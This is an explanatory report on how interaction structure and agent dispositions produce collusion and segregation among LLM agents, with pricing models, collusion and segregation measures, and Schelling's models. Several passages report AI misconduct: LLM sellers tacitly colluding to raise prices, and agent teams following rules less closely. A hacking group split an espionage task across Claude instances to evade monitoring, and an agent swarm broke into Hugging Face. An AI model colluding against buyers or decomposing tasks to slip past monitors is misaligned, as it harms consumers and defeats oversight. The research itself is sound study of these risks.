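# Collusion and segregation among AI agents: telling the effect of interaction structure from the effect of individual dispositions

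## What counts as a group outcome, a disposition and an interaction structure

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose its actions. The program gives the model a prompt (a written description of the agent's situation and task) and a record of past events, then carries out the action the model chooses, such as setting a price, sharing a post or sending a message. Many such agents interacting form a population. They may run on the same model or different ones, and they may belong to rival firms that never planned for their programs to interact.

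Some outcomes, such as the price level in a market or the pattern of who lives next to whom, exist only at the level of the population. Collusion and segregation are two such outcomes. Both can arise without anyone designing them, and it is hard to tell whether the cause lies in the agents or in the circumstances under which they met.

### Collusion and segregation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses "AI collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Usually the agents benefit and someone else is harmed. Markets are the standard case, because buyers depend on sellers competing. Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate, as when two shopkeepers agree by telephone to raise the price of milk. It is tacit when they coordinate only by watching and responding to each other's actions, as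 when two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road raise their prices together by watching each other's price boards.

Software may already have done the same. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and research cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. They take this as a strong sign that the algorithms adapted towards collusion, though high prices can have other causes. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of LLM agents in simulated markets, defines collusion by the agents' strategies, meaning how each agent would react. If one agent in a two-agent cartel undercuts the high price, the other responds with price cuts that make the undercutting unprofitable. Agents that have merely misread their market can charge the same high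 price even if they would not respond this way.

Intent plays no part in this definition, which is convenient, because it is hard to ascribe any to a simple trading algorithm.

Segregation is the separation of groups, in space or in a network, beyond what chance would produce. In a school canteen, older pupils may fill one end of the room and younger ones the other, though each pupil only picked a seat. In the classic study of such patterns, *Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1969) simulated members of two groups who settle in an area according to their preferences about the neighbourhood, and asked how much an observer can infer about those preferences from the resulting pattern. The observer usually can't infer much, because mild preferences can produce sharp separation.

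### Disposition, interaction structure and composition

A disposition is what an agent tends to do in a given situation, as determined by its model, training, prompt and goal. On the simplest philosophical analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstance C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) sets out this analysis and its difficulties. On this analysis, "this model tends to collude" is incomplete unless it specifies how many rivals the model faces, what information it has and what reward it can earn.

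A disposition can also be present without showing. A fragile glass in packing material would not break if struck, because the packing blocks the process that leads from blow to breakage. A market rule that hides rivals' prices could have a similar effect, because agents that would punish an undercutter if they saw one would never see one. Low prices in such a market therefore do not prove that the agents are disposed to compete.

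Interaction structure covers who meets, observes or talks to whom, how many agents there are, and the rules and payoffs under which they act. It includes topology, the pattern of links in a network. Composition is the mix of different agents in a population. It needs its own term because swapping one agent changes both the dispositions present and what the remaining agents face. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient LLM sellers kept prices above the competitive level more successfully than pairs that differed in patience. Differences in model size did not weaken collusion in this way, and the larger agent could anchor the high price while the smaller one followed.

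Four features of an agent system could be classed as either dispositions or parts of the interaction structure. A workable test is whether the agent would keep the feature in a different market.

- **The prompt** usually mixes both kinds of thing. "Maximise long-run profit" is an instruction and travels with the agent. "You have one rival, who charged 1.80 yesterday" describes the structure. An experimenter who rewrites both sentences at once will not know which of them mattered.
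- **Memory** belongs to the disposition if the owner builds it into the agent, and to the structure if the platform decides what record everybody gets. This can matter a great deal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), markets of LLM sellers ended near the monopoly price under some deployment set-ups and at the competitive level under others, and the competitive set-ups relied on summarised price histories and visible rival prices.
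- **The number of agents** is structure. How an agent responds to that number is disposition.
- **A goal set by the owner** counts as disposition, although the model underneath stays the same. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) the experimenters had each model write strategies under either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. The agents that result differ in disposition even where they share a model, so a finding about an agent is not automatically a finding about its model.

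### Why patient sellers can keep prices high

In economics, a game is a situation in which each party's payoff depends on what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two sellers of the same good have the same unit cost and compete once. If both charge more than cost, either can gain by slightly undercutting the other and taking all the customers. The only equilibrium of this one-shot game is for both to price at cost, and this is the competitive benchmark.

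Repetition opens other possibilities. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work through the basic case. Let *n* sellers share a total profit of π per round at some high price, and suppose that any undercutting sends everybody back to pricing at cost for good. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one euro in the next round; patient sellers have a δ close to 1. A seller that sticks to the high price earns

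π/n · (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts takes the whole π once and nothing afterwards. Sticking pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 2/3 for three. At δ = 0.60, each of two sellers can expect 1.25π from colluding and π from cheating, so the high price holds. With three sellers, each can expect only 0.83π from colluding, so the high price collapses even though the sellers are just as patient. At δ = 0.40 neither two nor three sellers can collude, and at δ = 0.70 both groups can, so whether adding a third seller matters depends on how patient the sellers are.

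Patience here depends on interaction structure as well as disposition. Ivaldi and colleagues count frequent interaction among the factors that help collusion. If a platform lets sellers reprice every hour instead of every week, the next round comes sooner, which raises δ per round for the same agents.

The punishment must cost the cheat more than the cheating brought in, and carrying it out must be in the punishers' own interest once the cheating has happened. Even when both conditions hold, the theory shows only that collusion is possible. Sellers with δ = 0.60 may also compete, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium they will reach, so experiments are needed to find out.

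### The two-by-two comparison

The smallest experiment that can separate dispositions from structure uses two models and two sets of rules. The numbers below are invented.

| Runs ending in collusion (invented) | Rules 1 | Rules 2 | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Model B | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Effect of the model | 40 points | 5 points | |

No single number describes how much of the collusion is due to structure, because changing the rules makes a difference of 50 percentage points with model A and 15 with model B. Splitting the 55-point difference between the bottom right cell (5%) and the top left (60%) gives different results depending on whether the rules or the model changes first. Starting from the bottom right cell, the same data attribute 15 of the 55 points (27%) to the rules if the rules change first, and 50 (91%) if the model does.

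Analysis of variance is a statistical method for dividing variation among its sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its use in genetics to estimate how much of the variation in a trait such as plant height is due to genes. The share depends on the population and the conditions in the study. If a laboratory tested model A and a near copy of it under different rules, it would find that almost all the variation in outcomes was due to the rules, because the models hardly differed.

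The table does support conditional statements, for example that with model A, moving from rules 1 to rules 2 lowers the collusion rate by 50 points. Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale. The rate falls by 50 points for A and 15 for B, but the difference looks much smaller in ratios, where A's rate falls to a sixth of its original value and B's to a quarter. Someone who has compared only A under rules 1 with B under rules 2 has no basis for attributing the difference to either the model or the rules. Many real events give an investigator only one cell of the table. The break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for example, was a group outcome with no comparison group.

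### Three positions

Many safety researchers hold that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe group. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in terms of logical composition that a group may lack properties its members have and may have properties that none of them has. For example, each member may accept correction while the group does not, and dangerous capabilities may appear only in the group. His clearest case is a hacking group that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had other instances of Claude carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm came from the combination of subtasks.

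*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, with a formal example, that two policies can be safe alone but unsafe together. The first policy never makes a forbidden request, and the second halts on every input when it runs alone. When they run together, the second makes a forbidden request, which a message from the first must have triggered. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question, and *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence from 12 business and software tasks. Teams of agents met their business goals better than single agents did but followed the rules of conduct less closely. The transcripts suggest that agents with a narrow subtask lost sight of constraints on the whole task.

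Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, make the strongest claim: topology determines safety, and alignment and model size only modulate the effect. They kept four role prompts fixed (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) and changed the order in which the agents judged synthetic credit applications, or had them vote in parallel before a judge. Changing the order alone shifted approval rates considerably. But the results from their parallel committees are evidence against the strong claim. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the committee approved about 98% of applicants, good and bad alike. With a 70-billion-parameter model, approval rose from 75% for weak applicants to 90% for strong ones. Both committees had the same topology, but only the one with the larger model would be useful to a lender.

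*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends the thesis but concedes a further weakness, that none of the studies it discusses establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The group may have brought out a fault the agents already had.

That suspicion leads to the opposite position, that outcomes mostly reflect the models' existing leanings. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, placed twelve agents on a ring, a star, a complete graph or a small-world network and had them revise their estimates of a claim's probability over eight rounds. Changing the network moved a model's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. However, the eight models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the agents were revising beliefs rather than setting prices, so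 none gained anything by undercutting the others. Topology is also only part of interaction structure, which can include the wording of messages, since a platform can prescribe their form. In Dhayalkar's larger simulations, changing the wording shifted the most sensitive model's final average belief by as much as 0.85.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a related doubt about an experiment in which randomly paired agents converged on a shared word. The agents might have converged because their models' training data covered this well-known game. The experimenters answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the group-level bias they found appeared with Llama-3.1 but not uniformly across models, and attribute it to interaction effects specific to each model.

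This answer is already a form of the view that dispositions and structure interact, which has the most direct evidence. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment of the two-by-two kind on the variety of ideas that groups of agents produce. The communication pattern affected variety, but the size of the effect depended on the personas in the prompts. It was much larger among agents in the role of senior researchers than among exploratory, less directive agents, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

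### What hangs on the answer

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) states outright that the individual agents alone are not a reliable guide to collective behaviour. If dispositions decided everything instead, a laboratory could test one copy of a model and know what a thousand would do. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, so current practice leans towards that assumption.

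*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reaches an intermediate conclusion. Its agents, all running on one small model, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. The probability that an agent shared the post was at most 0.01 when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Recording only the fraction, which is 20% in both cases, therefore gives wrong predictions of how far posts travel through a network. Tests that recorded both counts predicted the full simulations of 1,000 agents well. So testing a single agent can be enough to predict the group outcome if the test reproduces the circumstances the agent faces in the group. These agents had no memory and saw only the post and two counts, so there were few circumstances to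 test. There would be far more for sellers who remember and retaliate.

The choice of remedy also depends on the answer. In the invented table, replacing model A with model B removes 40 points of collusion under rules 1 but only 5 under rules 2, so a regulator who has already switched to rules 2 gains little by also regulating the model. The mechanism matters as much as the size of the effect. Hiding rivals' prices might disable a cartel that keeps prices high by punishing members who undercut it, but it would do little to correct sellers who charge too much because they misjudge demand.

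An investigator should first write down which outcome needs explaining, who the agents are and what rules they act under. The next step is to choose a measure with a meaningful zero, such as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture. The investigator then needs a baseline that shows what the same rules produce with very simple agents and what the same agents do alone. After that, the investigator can change the rules while keeping the agents, then change the agents while keeping the rules, and test all four combinations if the budget allows. The remedy comes last and needs its own test in the setting where people intend to use it.

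## Choosing a measure of collusion or segregation

A measure of collusion needs two reference points, the outcome under competition and the outcome a cartel would choose, while a measure of segregation needs the outcome that chance would produce. Experimenters can calculate all of these in a simulated market or town because they wrote the rules. The choice of measure still matters, because the same prices can look like mild, strong or no collusion depending on how a paper reports them.

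### The logit duopoly

Most studies of pricing agents use the same simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* to study Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. Researchers working on LLM agents later adopted it, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the field's standard benchmark environment.

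Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each buyer takes one of them or nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/m) / [exp((a − p₁)/m) + exp((a − p₂)/m) + 1].

Here a is the quality of the products, the 1 represents the option of buying nothing, and m measures how much buyers' tastes differ. Nearly all buyers choose a slightly cheaper product when m is small, but most stay with the product they like when m is large. Seller 1 earns (p₁ − c)q₁, where c is the cost per unit. The usual values are a = 2, c = 1 and m = 0.25.

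A seller who raises its price a little earns more per unit but loses some buyers. If both sellers charge the same price p, the gain and the loss balance when p − c = m/(1 − q). Together with the demand formula, this gives a competitive benchmark price of about 1.473, at which each seller serves 47% of buyers and earns 0.223. A single owner of both products would lose profit only from buyers who stop buying, not from those who switch between the two. Its condition is p − c = m/(1 − 2q), which gives the monopoly price of about 1.925 and a profit of 0.337 per product.

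The competitive price in this market is 47% above cost, so a comfortable margin is not a sign of collusion here. In the earlier example, sellers with identical goods competed the price down to cost. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same contrast between the textbook model and logit demand. Interpreting a margin over cost therefore requires knowing the demand model.

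### Three ways to report the same price

Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. That is 15% above the competitive price. It is also 50% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. And since each seller earns 0.304, the profit-gain index of Calvano and colleagues is

(0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.71.

All three figures are correct. The index exceeds 50% because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and hardly at all near the monopoly price. When the price is three-quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, sellers already collect 92% of the extra profit.

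| Both sellers charge | Profit of each | Profit-gain index | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.71 | 0.508 |
| 1.812 | 0.329 | 0.92 | 0.414 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 0.327 |
| 2.14 | 0.304 | 0.71 | 0.190 |

Readers can easily rank results wrongly if they compare papers without converting the figures to the same measure. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that pairs of patient LLM sellers charged an average price of 1.80, which is 22% more than the competitive price. If both sellers charge 1.80, their profit-gain index is about 91%. That is slightly above the range of 70% to 90% that Calvano and colleagues report for their Q-learning sellers, although the 22% figure makes the LLM sellers seem to have colluded far less.

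This conversion works only if the sellers charge nearly the same steady price. If one charges 1.50 and the other 1.90, the average is again 1.70, but most buyers go to the cheaper seller and the index drops to 0.28. If a paper publishes only average prices, readers may not be able to recover the profits.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the index. When both sellers charge 2.14, they overshoot the monopoly price, lose customers, and earn the same as at 1.70, but buyers are much worse off. Their surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, is 0.190 instead of 0.508. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) calls it irrational to price above the monopoly level. That is true of a seller who knows the demand curve, but LLM agents in these experiments usually have to guess it.

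Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four LLM sellers and found prices far above the monopoly level. When all the sellers ran on a small GPT model, they charged 2.62 on average, against a monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers, and their mean profit-gain index was −0.15. Prices far above monopoly can thus produce a negative index, which taken alone would suggest fierce competition. An index of −0.40, for example, would fit a market where all four sellers charge 1.14 or one where they all charge 3.00. Lee therefore reports a price index beside the profit index and sorts the runs into five categories, with separate ones for prices far above monopoly and for prices below cost.

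Sorting runs also guards against misleading averages, since hardly any individual run may resemble the mean. In the markets of four Gemini sellers, the median index was 0.87 and the mean was 0.72, because 4 of the 20 runs froze at 3.00.

### Recomputing the competitive benchmark

Most of this literature measures collusion relative to the one-shot Nash equilibrium, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out, but that equilibrium changes with the number of sellers. For four sellers, Lee gives a competitive price of 1.331 and a monopoly price of 2.054, with profits per seller of 0.0815 and 0.2011. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price because competition is stronger, and it raises the monopoly price because a larger cartel controls more of the buyers' options. A price of 1.70 is therefore 15% above the competitive price with two sellers and 28% above it with four.

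*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies the number of sellers from two to five but compares every price with the two-seller benchmark of 1.47. The next table shows its figures recomputed from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Price reached | Reported rise over competition | Own competitive price | Rise over own competitive price | Share of the way to own monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
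| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.514 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

Collusion still weakens from three sellers to five, but not by the published amount. Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price for three. Five sellers stayed 15% above the competitive price, although in the published figures they had almost returned to it. The 15% is on the low side, because those runs never settled and the table gives the lowest price at the end of each.

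The zero point can also shift because Q-learning sellers choose from a fixed list of prices, which may not include the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues used 15 prices, and the two nearest to the competitive price of 1.473 are about 1.467 and 1.505. Sellers who settle on 1.505 only because 1.473 is not on the list have a profit-gain index of about 12%, and those who settle on 1.467 have an index of about −2%. An index of 10% from such an experiment is therefore not evidence of collusion.

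Outside the laboratory, the investigator does not know m. If buyers' tastes differ more than the investigator thinks, and m is 0.42 instead of the usual 0.25, the competitive price is about 1.70. An investigator who assumed 0.25 would then report an index of 0.71 even though both sellers were competing as hard as they could.

### Market division when sellers choose quantities

In Cournot competition, sellers decide how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Sellers who deal in several goods can collude by market division, in which each leaves one good to the other.

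Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied collusion between two LLM firms that sell two goods, following an experiment by Lin and colleagues. There, the price of each good is 100 minus half the two firms' combined output of it. One firm makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete, each produces 46.7 units of the good it makes for 40 and 26.7 of the other.

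Two measures reveal a departure from this pattern. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for one good (the Herfindahl-Hirschman index). With two firms, it ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a single seller. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across goods divided by its mean. With two goods, it ranges from 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both to 1 if it makes only one. Under competition in this market, concentration is 0.54 and specialisation is 0.27, because each firm makes more of the good it can produce more cheaply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore report how far each measure exceeds its competitive value, as a fraction of that value, and grade the result in tiers from "no evidence" to "severe".

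Lin's agents reportedly often settled near 80 and 5. If these are the two firms' outputs of one good, concentration is 0.89, an excess of 0.66, and specialisation is 0.88, an excess of 2.24, where anything above 1.5 counts as severe. Yet the firms together produce 85 units, more than the 73.3 of the competitive outcome, so the price is 57.5 instead of 63.3 and buyers are better off. Each firm earns about 1,438, against 1,444 under competition and 1,800 under a well-run division of the market, so the profit-gain index is −0.02. The agents divided the market but overproduced so much that they gained nothing from it. Whether this is collusion depends on whether collusion has to cause harm, which readers can't determine from a paper that reports only market shares.

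The excess ratio is also undefined in the simplest case, where both firms have the same costs for both goods, because competition then gives a specialisation of 0 and the ratio divides by it. The difference from the competitive value avoids this problem.

### Segregation in districts, neighbourhoods and networks

The dissimilarity index compares how two groups spread over districts, which for software agents might be servers or chat rooms. For each district, take the share of group A that lives there and the share of group B that lives there. The index is half the sum of the absolute differences:

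D = ½ Σ |Aᵢ/A − Bᵢ/B|.

Suppose group A has 40, 30, 20 and 10 members in four districts and group B has 10, 20, 30 and 40. The districts' shares of the two groups differ by 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30. These differences add up to 0.80, and D is half that sum, or 0.40. This means 40 of A's 100 members would have to move for every district to have the same mix.

The value of D depends on where the district boundaries are. If we merge the first district with the fourth and the second with the third, each new district holds 50 members of each group, so D falls to 0 although nobody has moved. The index also ignores which districts are next to each other, so four districts in a row get the same score whether they are sorted by composition or shuffled.

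On a grid such as Schelling's, the usual measure is the mean share of like neighbours, which doesn't require districts. It is the fraction of an agent's neighbours who belong to its own group, averaged over all agents. If everyone in a district counts as a neighbour, the example above gives 0.59, whereas random placement would give just under 0.50. The value under random placement depends on group sizes. In a population split 80 to 20, it is about 0.68, because most agents belong to the majority and so do most of their neighbours.

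For networks, the assortativity coefficient builds this correction in. Let s be the share of links that join two members of the same group, and s₀ the share one would expect if the ends of the links were paired at random. Then

r = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

The quantity s₀ is the sum of the squares of each group's share of all link ends. If two groups each hold half the ends, s₀ is 0.50, and a network in which 70 of 100 links stay within a group has r = 0.40. If one of the two groups holds 90% of the ends, s₀ is 0.82, and a network with 82% of its links inside groups shows no assortativity (r = 0). The coefficient r is 1 when all links stay within groups and negative when unlike agents link more often than expected by chance.

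### How much segregation chance produces

A dissimilarity index of 0 requires a perfectly even spread, which random placement almost never produces. The average index under random placement is higher when districts are smaller. In a big town with two equal groups, it is about 0.08 if each district holds 100 people, 0.25 if it holds 10, and 0.38 if it holds 4. An observed index of 0.40 would therefore be strong evidence of segregation with districts of 100 people, but very little evidence with districts of 4.

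To correct for this, researchers can randomly shuffle the group labels among the occupied places, recompute the index, and repeat perhaps a thousand times to see what values chance alone produces. For the four districts above, with 50 residents each, the shuffled index averages about 0.10, well below the observed 0.40. The spread of the shuffled values matters as much as their average, because in a small population the index for a single random map can be far from that average.

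For a network, the investigator finds the chance value by rewiring the links at random while keeping each agent's number of links fixed. Here too it need not be 0. For example, in a complete graph of twelve agents, six from each group, every agent is linked to every other. Since an agent cannot link to itself, each has five neighbours from its own group and six from the other, which gives r = −0.09. No rewiring of this network is possible, so its chance value is also −0.09.

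### High prices and clustered maps have several causes

When both sellers charge 1.70, either could raise its profit for that round from 0.304 to 0.321 by cutting its price to about 1.57, which would reduce its rival's profit to 0.235. Calvano and colleagues ask why neither does. The sellers may expect a cut to bring retaliation, or they may be missing an opportunity. If both mistakenly believed that m was 0.42, 1.70 would be each seller's best reply to the other even without the threat of punishment. Calvano and colleagues cite research suggesting that revenue-management software can make a similar mistake if it ignores competitors when it estimates demand. The profit-gain index would be 0.71 in either case, so telling the two apart requires testing what happens after one seller cuts its price.

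Researchers disagree about whether such a test belongs in the definition. Calvano and colleagues define collusion by the sellers' strategies, as *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* does. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design, although it also studies the agents' strategies. The outcome definition suits a regulator who wants to know whether buyers are overpaying, but it doesn't help the regulator choose a remedy.

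Different causes can also produce the same segregation index. The index of 0.40 in the four districts could result from agents moving towards their own group, from a rule that fills districts in order of arrival, if most of group A arrived early, or from a difference in budgets between the groups. In a network, agents may link to others like themselves or become alike after linking, and a single snapshot cannot show whether the similarity or the link came first.

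*Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM agents to simulate the decline of China's Grand Canal. The rebellion rate averaged 0.54 in the 15 towns beside the canal and 0.24 in the 12 others, so a map of the rebels would show a clear cluster along the canal. The cluster could form without rebels seeking each other out, because the canal's decay raised transport costs and removed work specifically in those towns. But rebels also chose how to mobilise and spread propaganda, so recruitment between neighbours could have added to the cluster. The software can restart a run from a saved moment with one condition changed. If rebels still clustered along the canal in a restarted run where it stayed navigable, its decay could not be the whole explanation.

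## Finding out what the rules produce with very simple agents

An investigator can keep the interaction structure and replace the agents with much simpler ones that follow one fixed rule or draw numbers at random. This can show how much of the segregation or collusion the rules would produce with almost any agents, which an index of the outcome does not show. If segregation or high prices still appear, they don't require planning, language or intent. In *Emergence*, a review of how systems acquire properties that their parts lack, McKenzie (2025) describes this as a general use of toy models, which may reveal the minimal requirements for a collective property.

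### Schelling's board

The best-known baseline of this kind is the segregation model that Schelling introduced in 1969. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he ran it by hand with counters on a 13-by-16 board. The procedure has five steps.

1. Place two groups of agents at random on the squares and leave 25% to 30% of the squares vacant.
2. Give every agent the same threshold, the smallest share of neighbours from its own group that it will accept. Its neighbours are the agents on the eight surrounding squares.
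3. Find the agents whose share of like neighbours is below the threshold. These are the discontented ones.
4. Move each of them in turn to the nearest vacant square that meets its threshold.
5. Repeat, because each move changes the neighbourhoods at both ends, until nobody who wants to move can find a suitable square.

If three of an agent's eight neighbours are from its own group, its same-group share is 37.5%. The agent stays if its threshold is one third and leaves if its threshold is one half, although its surroundings are the same in both cases.

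The agents have no memory and don't anticipate what others will do. They also don't dislike the other group as such, since an agent with a threshold of one half is content when half its neighbours belong to that group.

### Why the moves add up

When an agent moves, only the pairs of neighbours that include it change. Suppose the agent above leaves its three like and five unlike neighbours for a square with five like and three unlike ones. It now has two fewer unlike neighbours, so the whole city has two fewer unlike adjacent pairs. The move may make other agents discontented, but the same arithmetic applies when they move.

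Vacant squares complicate this a little. An agent with one like and two unlike neighbours (33%) might move to a square with four of each (50%). It meets its threshold there, yet the city now has two more unlike pairs than before. It also has three more like pairs, which suggests a quantity that does rise every time. Let L be the number of like pairs in the city, U the number of unlike pairs and τ the threshold. A square with l like and u unlike neighbours is acceptable if l ≥ τ(l + u), or

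(1 − τ)l − τu ≥ 0.

A discontented agent leaves a square where the left side is negative and goes to one where it is zero or more. So the total for the city,

(1 − τ)L − τU,

rises with every move. With a threshold of one half, this means that like pairs gain on unlike pairs at each step and never lose ground. The total can't rise for ever on a finite board, so the process has to stop, though some agents may still be discontented when it does.

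This ratchet doesn't by itself imply much segregation. On a board with a chequered pattern, every agent has four like and four unlike neighbours, so with a threshold of one half all of them are content and none moves. Mixed arrangements that satisfy everyone therefore exist, but agents who start from random positions and move one at a time don't reach them.

### How much segregation mild thresholds produce

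One of Schelling's runs had 138 agents in two groups of nearly equal size, with a threshold of one half. At the start, about half of the average agent's neighbours belonged to its own group, and 43 agents were discontented. By the end, the average share of like neighbours was five sixths in one group and four fifths in the other, and the proportion of agents with no unlike neighbours had risen from 10% to about 40%. Schelling then repeated the run from the same starting positions but moved the agents in a different order, and this time two thirds ended with no unlike neighbours. The order of moves is part of the interaction structure, so even with agents this simple, the size of the effect depends on a detail that few people would think to report.

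The share of like neighbours that agents demand makes a large difference to how segregated they become. When agents demanded about one third, Schelling found fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, a like share below 60%. When they demanded one half or more, the ratio was at least four to one, or 80%. This is partly because more agents start out discontented when the threshold is higher. With eight neighbours drawn at random from two equal groups, 14% of agents have fewer than the three like neighbours needed to meet a demand of one third, and 36% have fewer than the four needed to meet a demand of one half. A higher threshold also makes each mover settle among more of its own group and makes the agents left behind more likely to follow.

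Schelling also tried agents who wanted at least three of the eight squares around them to hold agents like themselves, and did not care whether the other squares held unlike agents or were empty. Just over 75% of their neighbours ended up being like them, and 38% of the agents had no unlike neighbours. The map looked much like the one from agents who insisted on not being outnumbered.

Mathematicians have since proved some of these results for a version without vacancies. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2018), in *Minority population in the one-dimensional Schelling model of segregation*, place the agents on a ring and let two discontented agents from different groups swap places if neither ends up with fewer neighbours from its own group. They assume large neighbourhoods and a much larger ring. If one group makes up at most a quarter of the population, the ring stays almost unchanged for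 any threshold up to one half. Above one half, the two groups almost always separate completely.

The jump comes from the borders between blocks. An agent at the edge of a solid block has its own group on one side and the other group on the other side, so about half its neighbours are like it. If the threshold is below one half, the agent is content and the border stays. If the threshold is higher, agents on both sides of every border remain discontented, and swaps continue until only two blocks are left. The result also depends on the rule that agents move by swapping. A small minority with a threshold of one half is mostly discontented on this ring, but its members have hardly anyone to swap with because almost the whole majority is content. On Schelling's board, they could gather by moving to vacant squares, without needing a partner.

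### When a rule and a preference have the same effect

Schelling's 1971 paper includes another model, of a single area with a fixed boundary, such as a club or a school. Everyone inside counts the same neighbours. Agents differ in tolerance, the highest ratio of the other group to their own that they will accept, and they leave when the actual ratio exceeds it.

Suppose each of two groups has 100 agents. The most tolerant accept up to five members of the other group for each member of their own, the least tolerant accept none, and the rest are spread evenly between. If the n most tolerant members of group A are in an area, the least tolerant of them accepts a ratio of 5(1 − n/100), so all n are content with up to 5n(1 − n/100) members of group B. For n = 80 this comes to 80, so 80 members of each group can share the area, and the mixture recovers from moderate disturbances. If the most tolerant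 accept a ratio of only two, the same calculation gives 50 of each, but that mixture is unstable and the area ends up with only one group.

If group B has only 50 members and the maximum ratio is again five, B will tolerate at most 62 members of group A, however many of its own members stay. More than 62 members of A are willing to come in, so eventually all of B leaves. If the club admits no more than 40 members of A, always the most tolerant ones, a stable mixture of 40 members from each group becomes possible.

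Schelling points out that the mix inside the area is the same whether the cap keeps out the other 60 members of A or they refuse to live with any of B. An investigator who saw only the final numbers would therefore have equal reason to attribute them to the structure or to the dispositions. The example also shows that replacing some agents with less tolerant ones can make an area more integrated, so where agents live is not a reliable guide to their average tolerance.

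### Agents who prefer mixed neighbourhoods

Schelling's agents accept mixed neighbourhoods without seeking them. Zhang (2004) showed in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world* that segregation can emerge and persist even if every person would most like to live in a neighbourhood that is half black and half white. Pancs and Vriend (2007) reached a similar result in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* for agents who always move to the best place on offer. They wrote in an earlier version of the abstract that such moves "will lead to" segregation, but changed this to "may lead to" in the published version. They take the result as a reason to doubt that policies promoting tolerance would integrate a city.

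A preference function from van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, illustrates the mechanism numerically. Let x be the share of an agent's own group in a neighbourhood. The agent scores the neighbourhood 2x if x is below one half and 1.75 − 1.5x otherwise. An even mix gets the highest score, 1. A neighbourhood made up entirely of the agent's own group scores 0.25, and one made up entirely of the other group scores 0.

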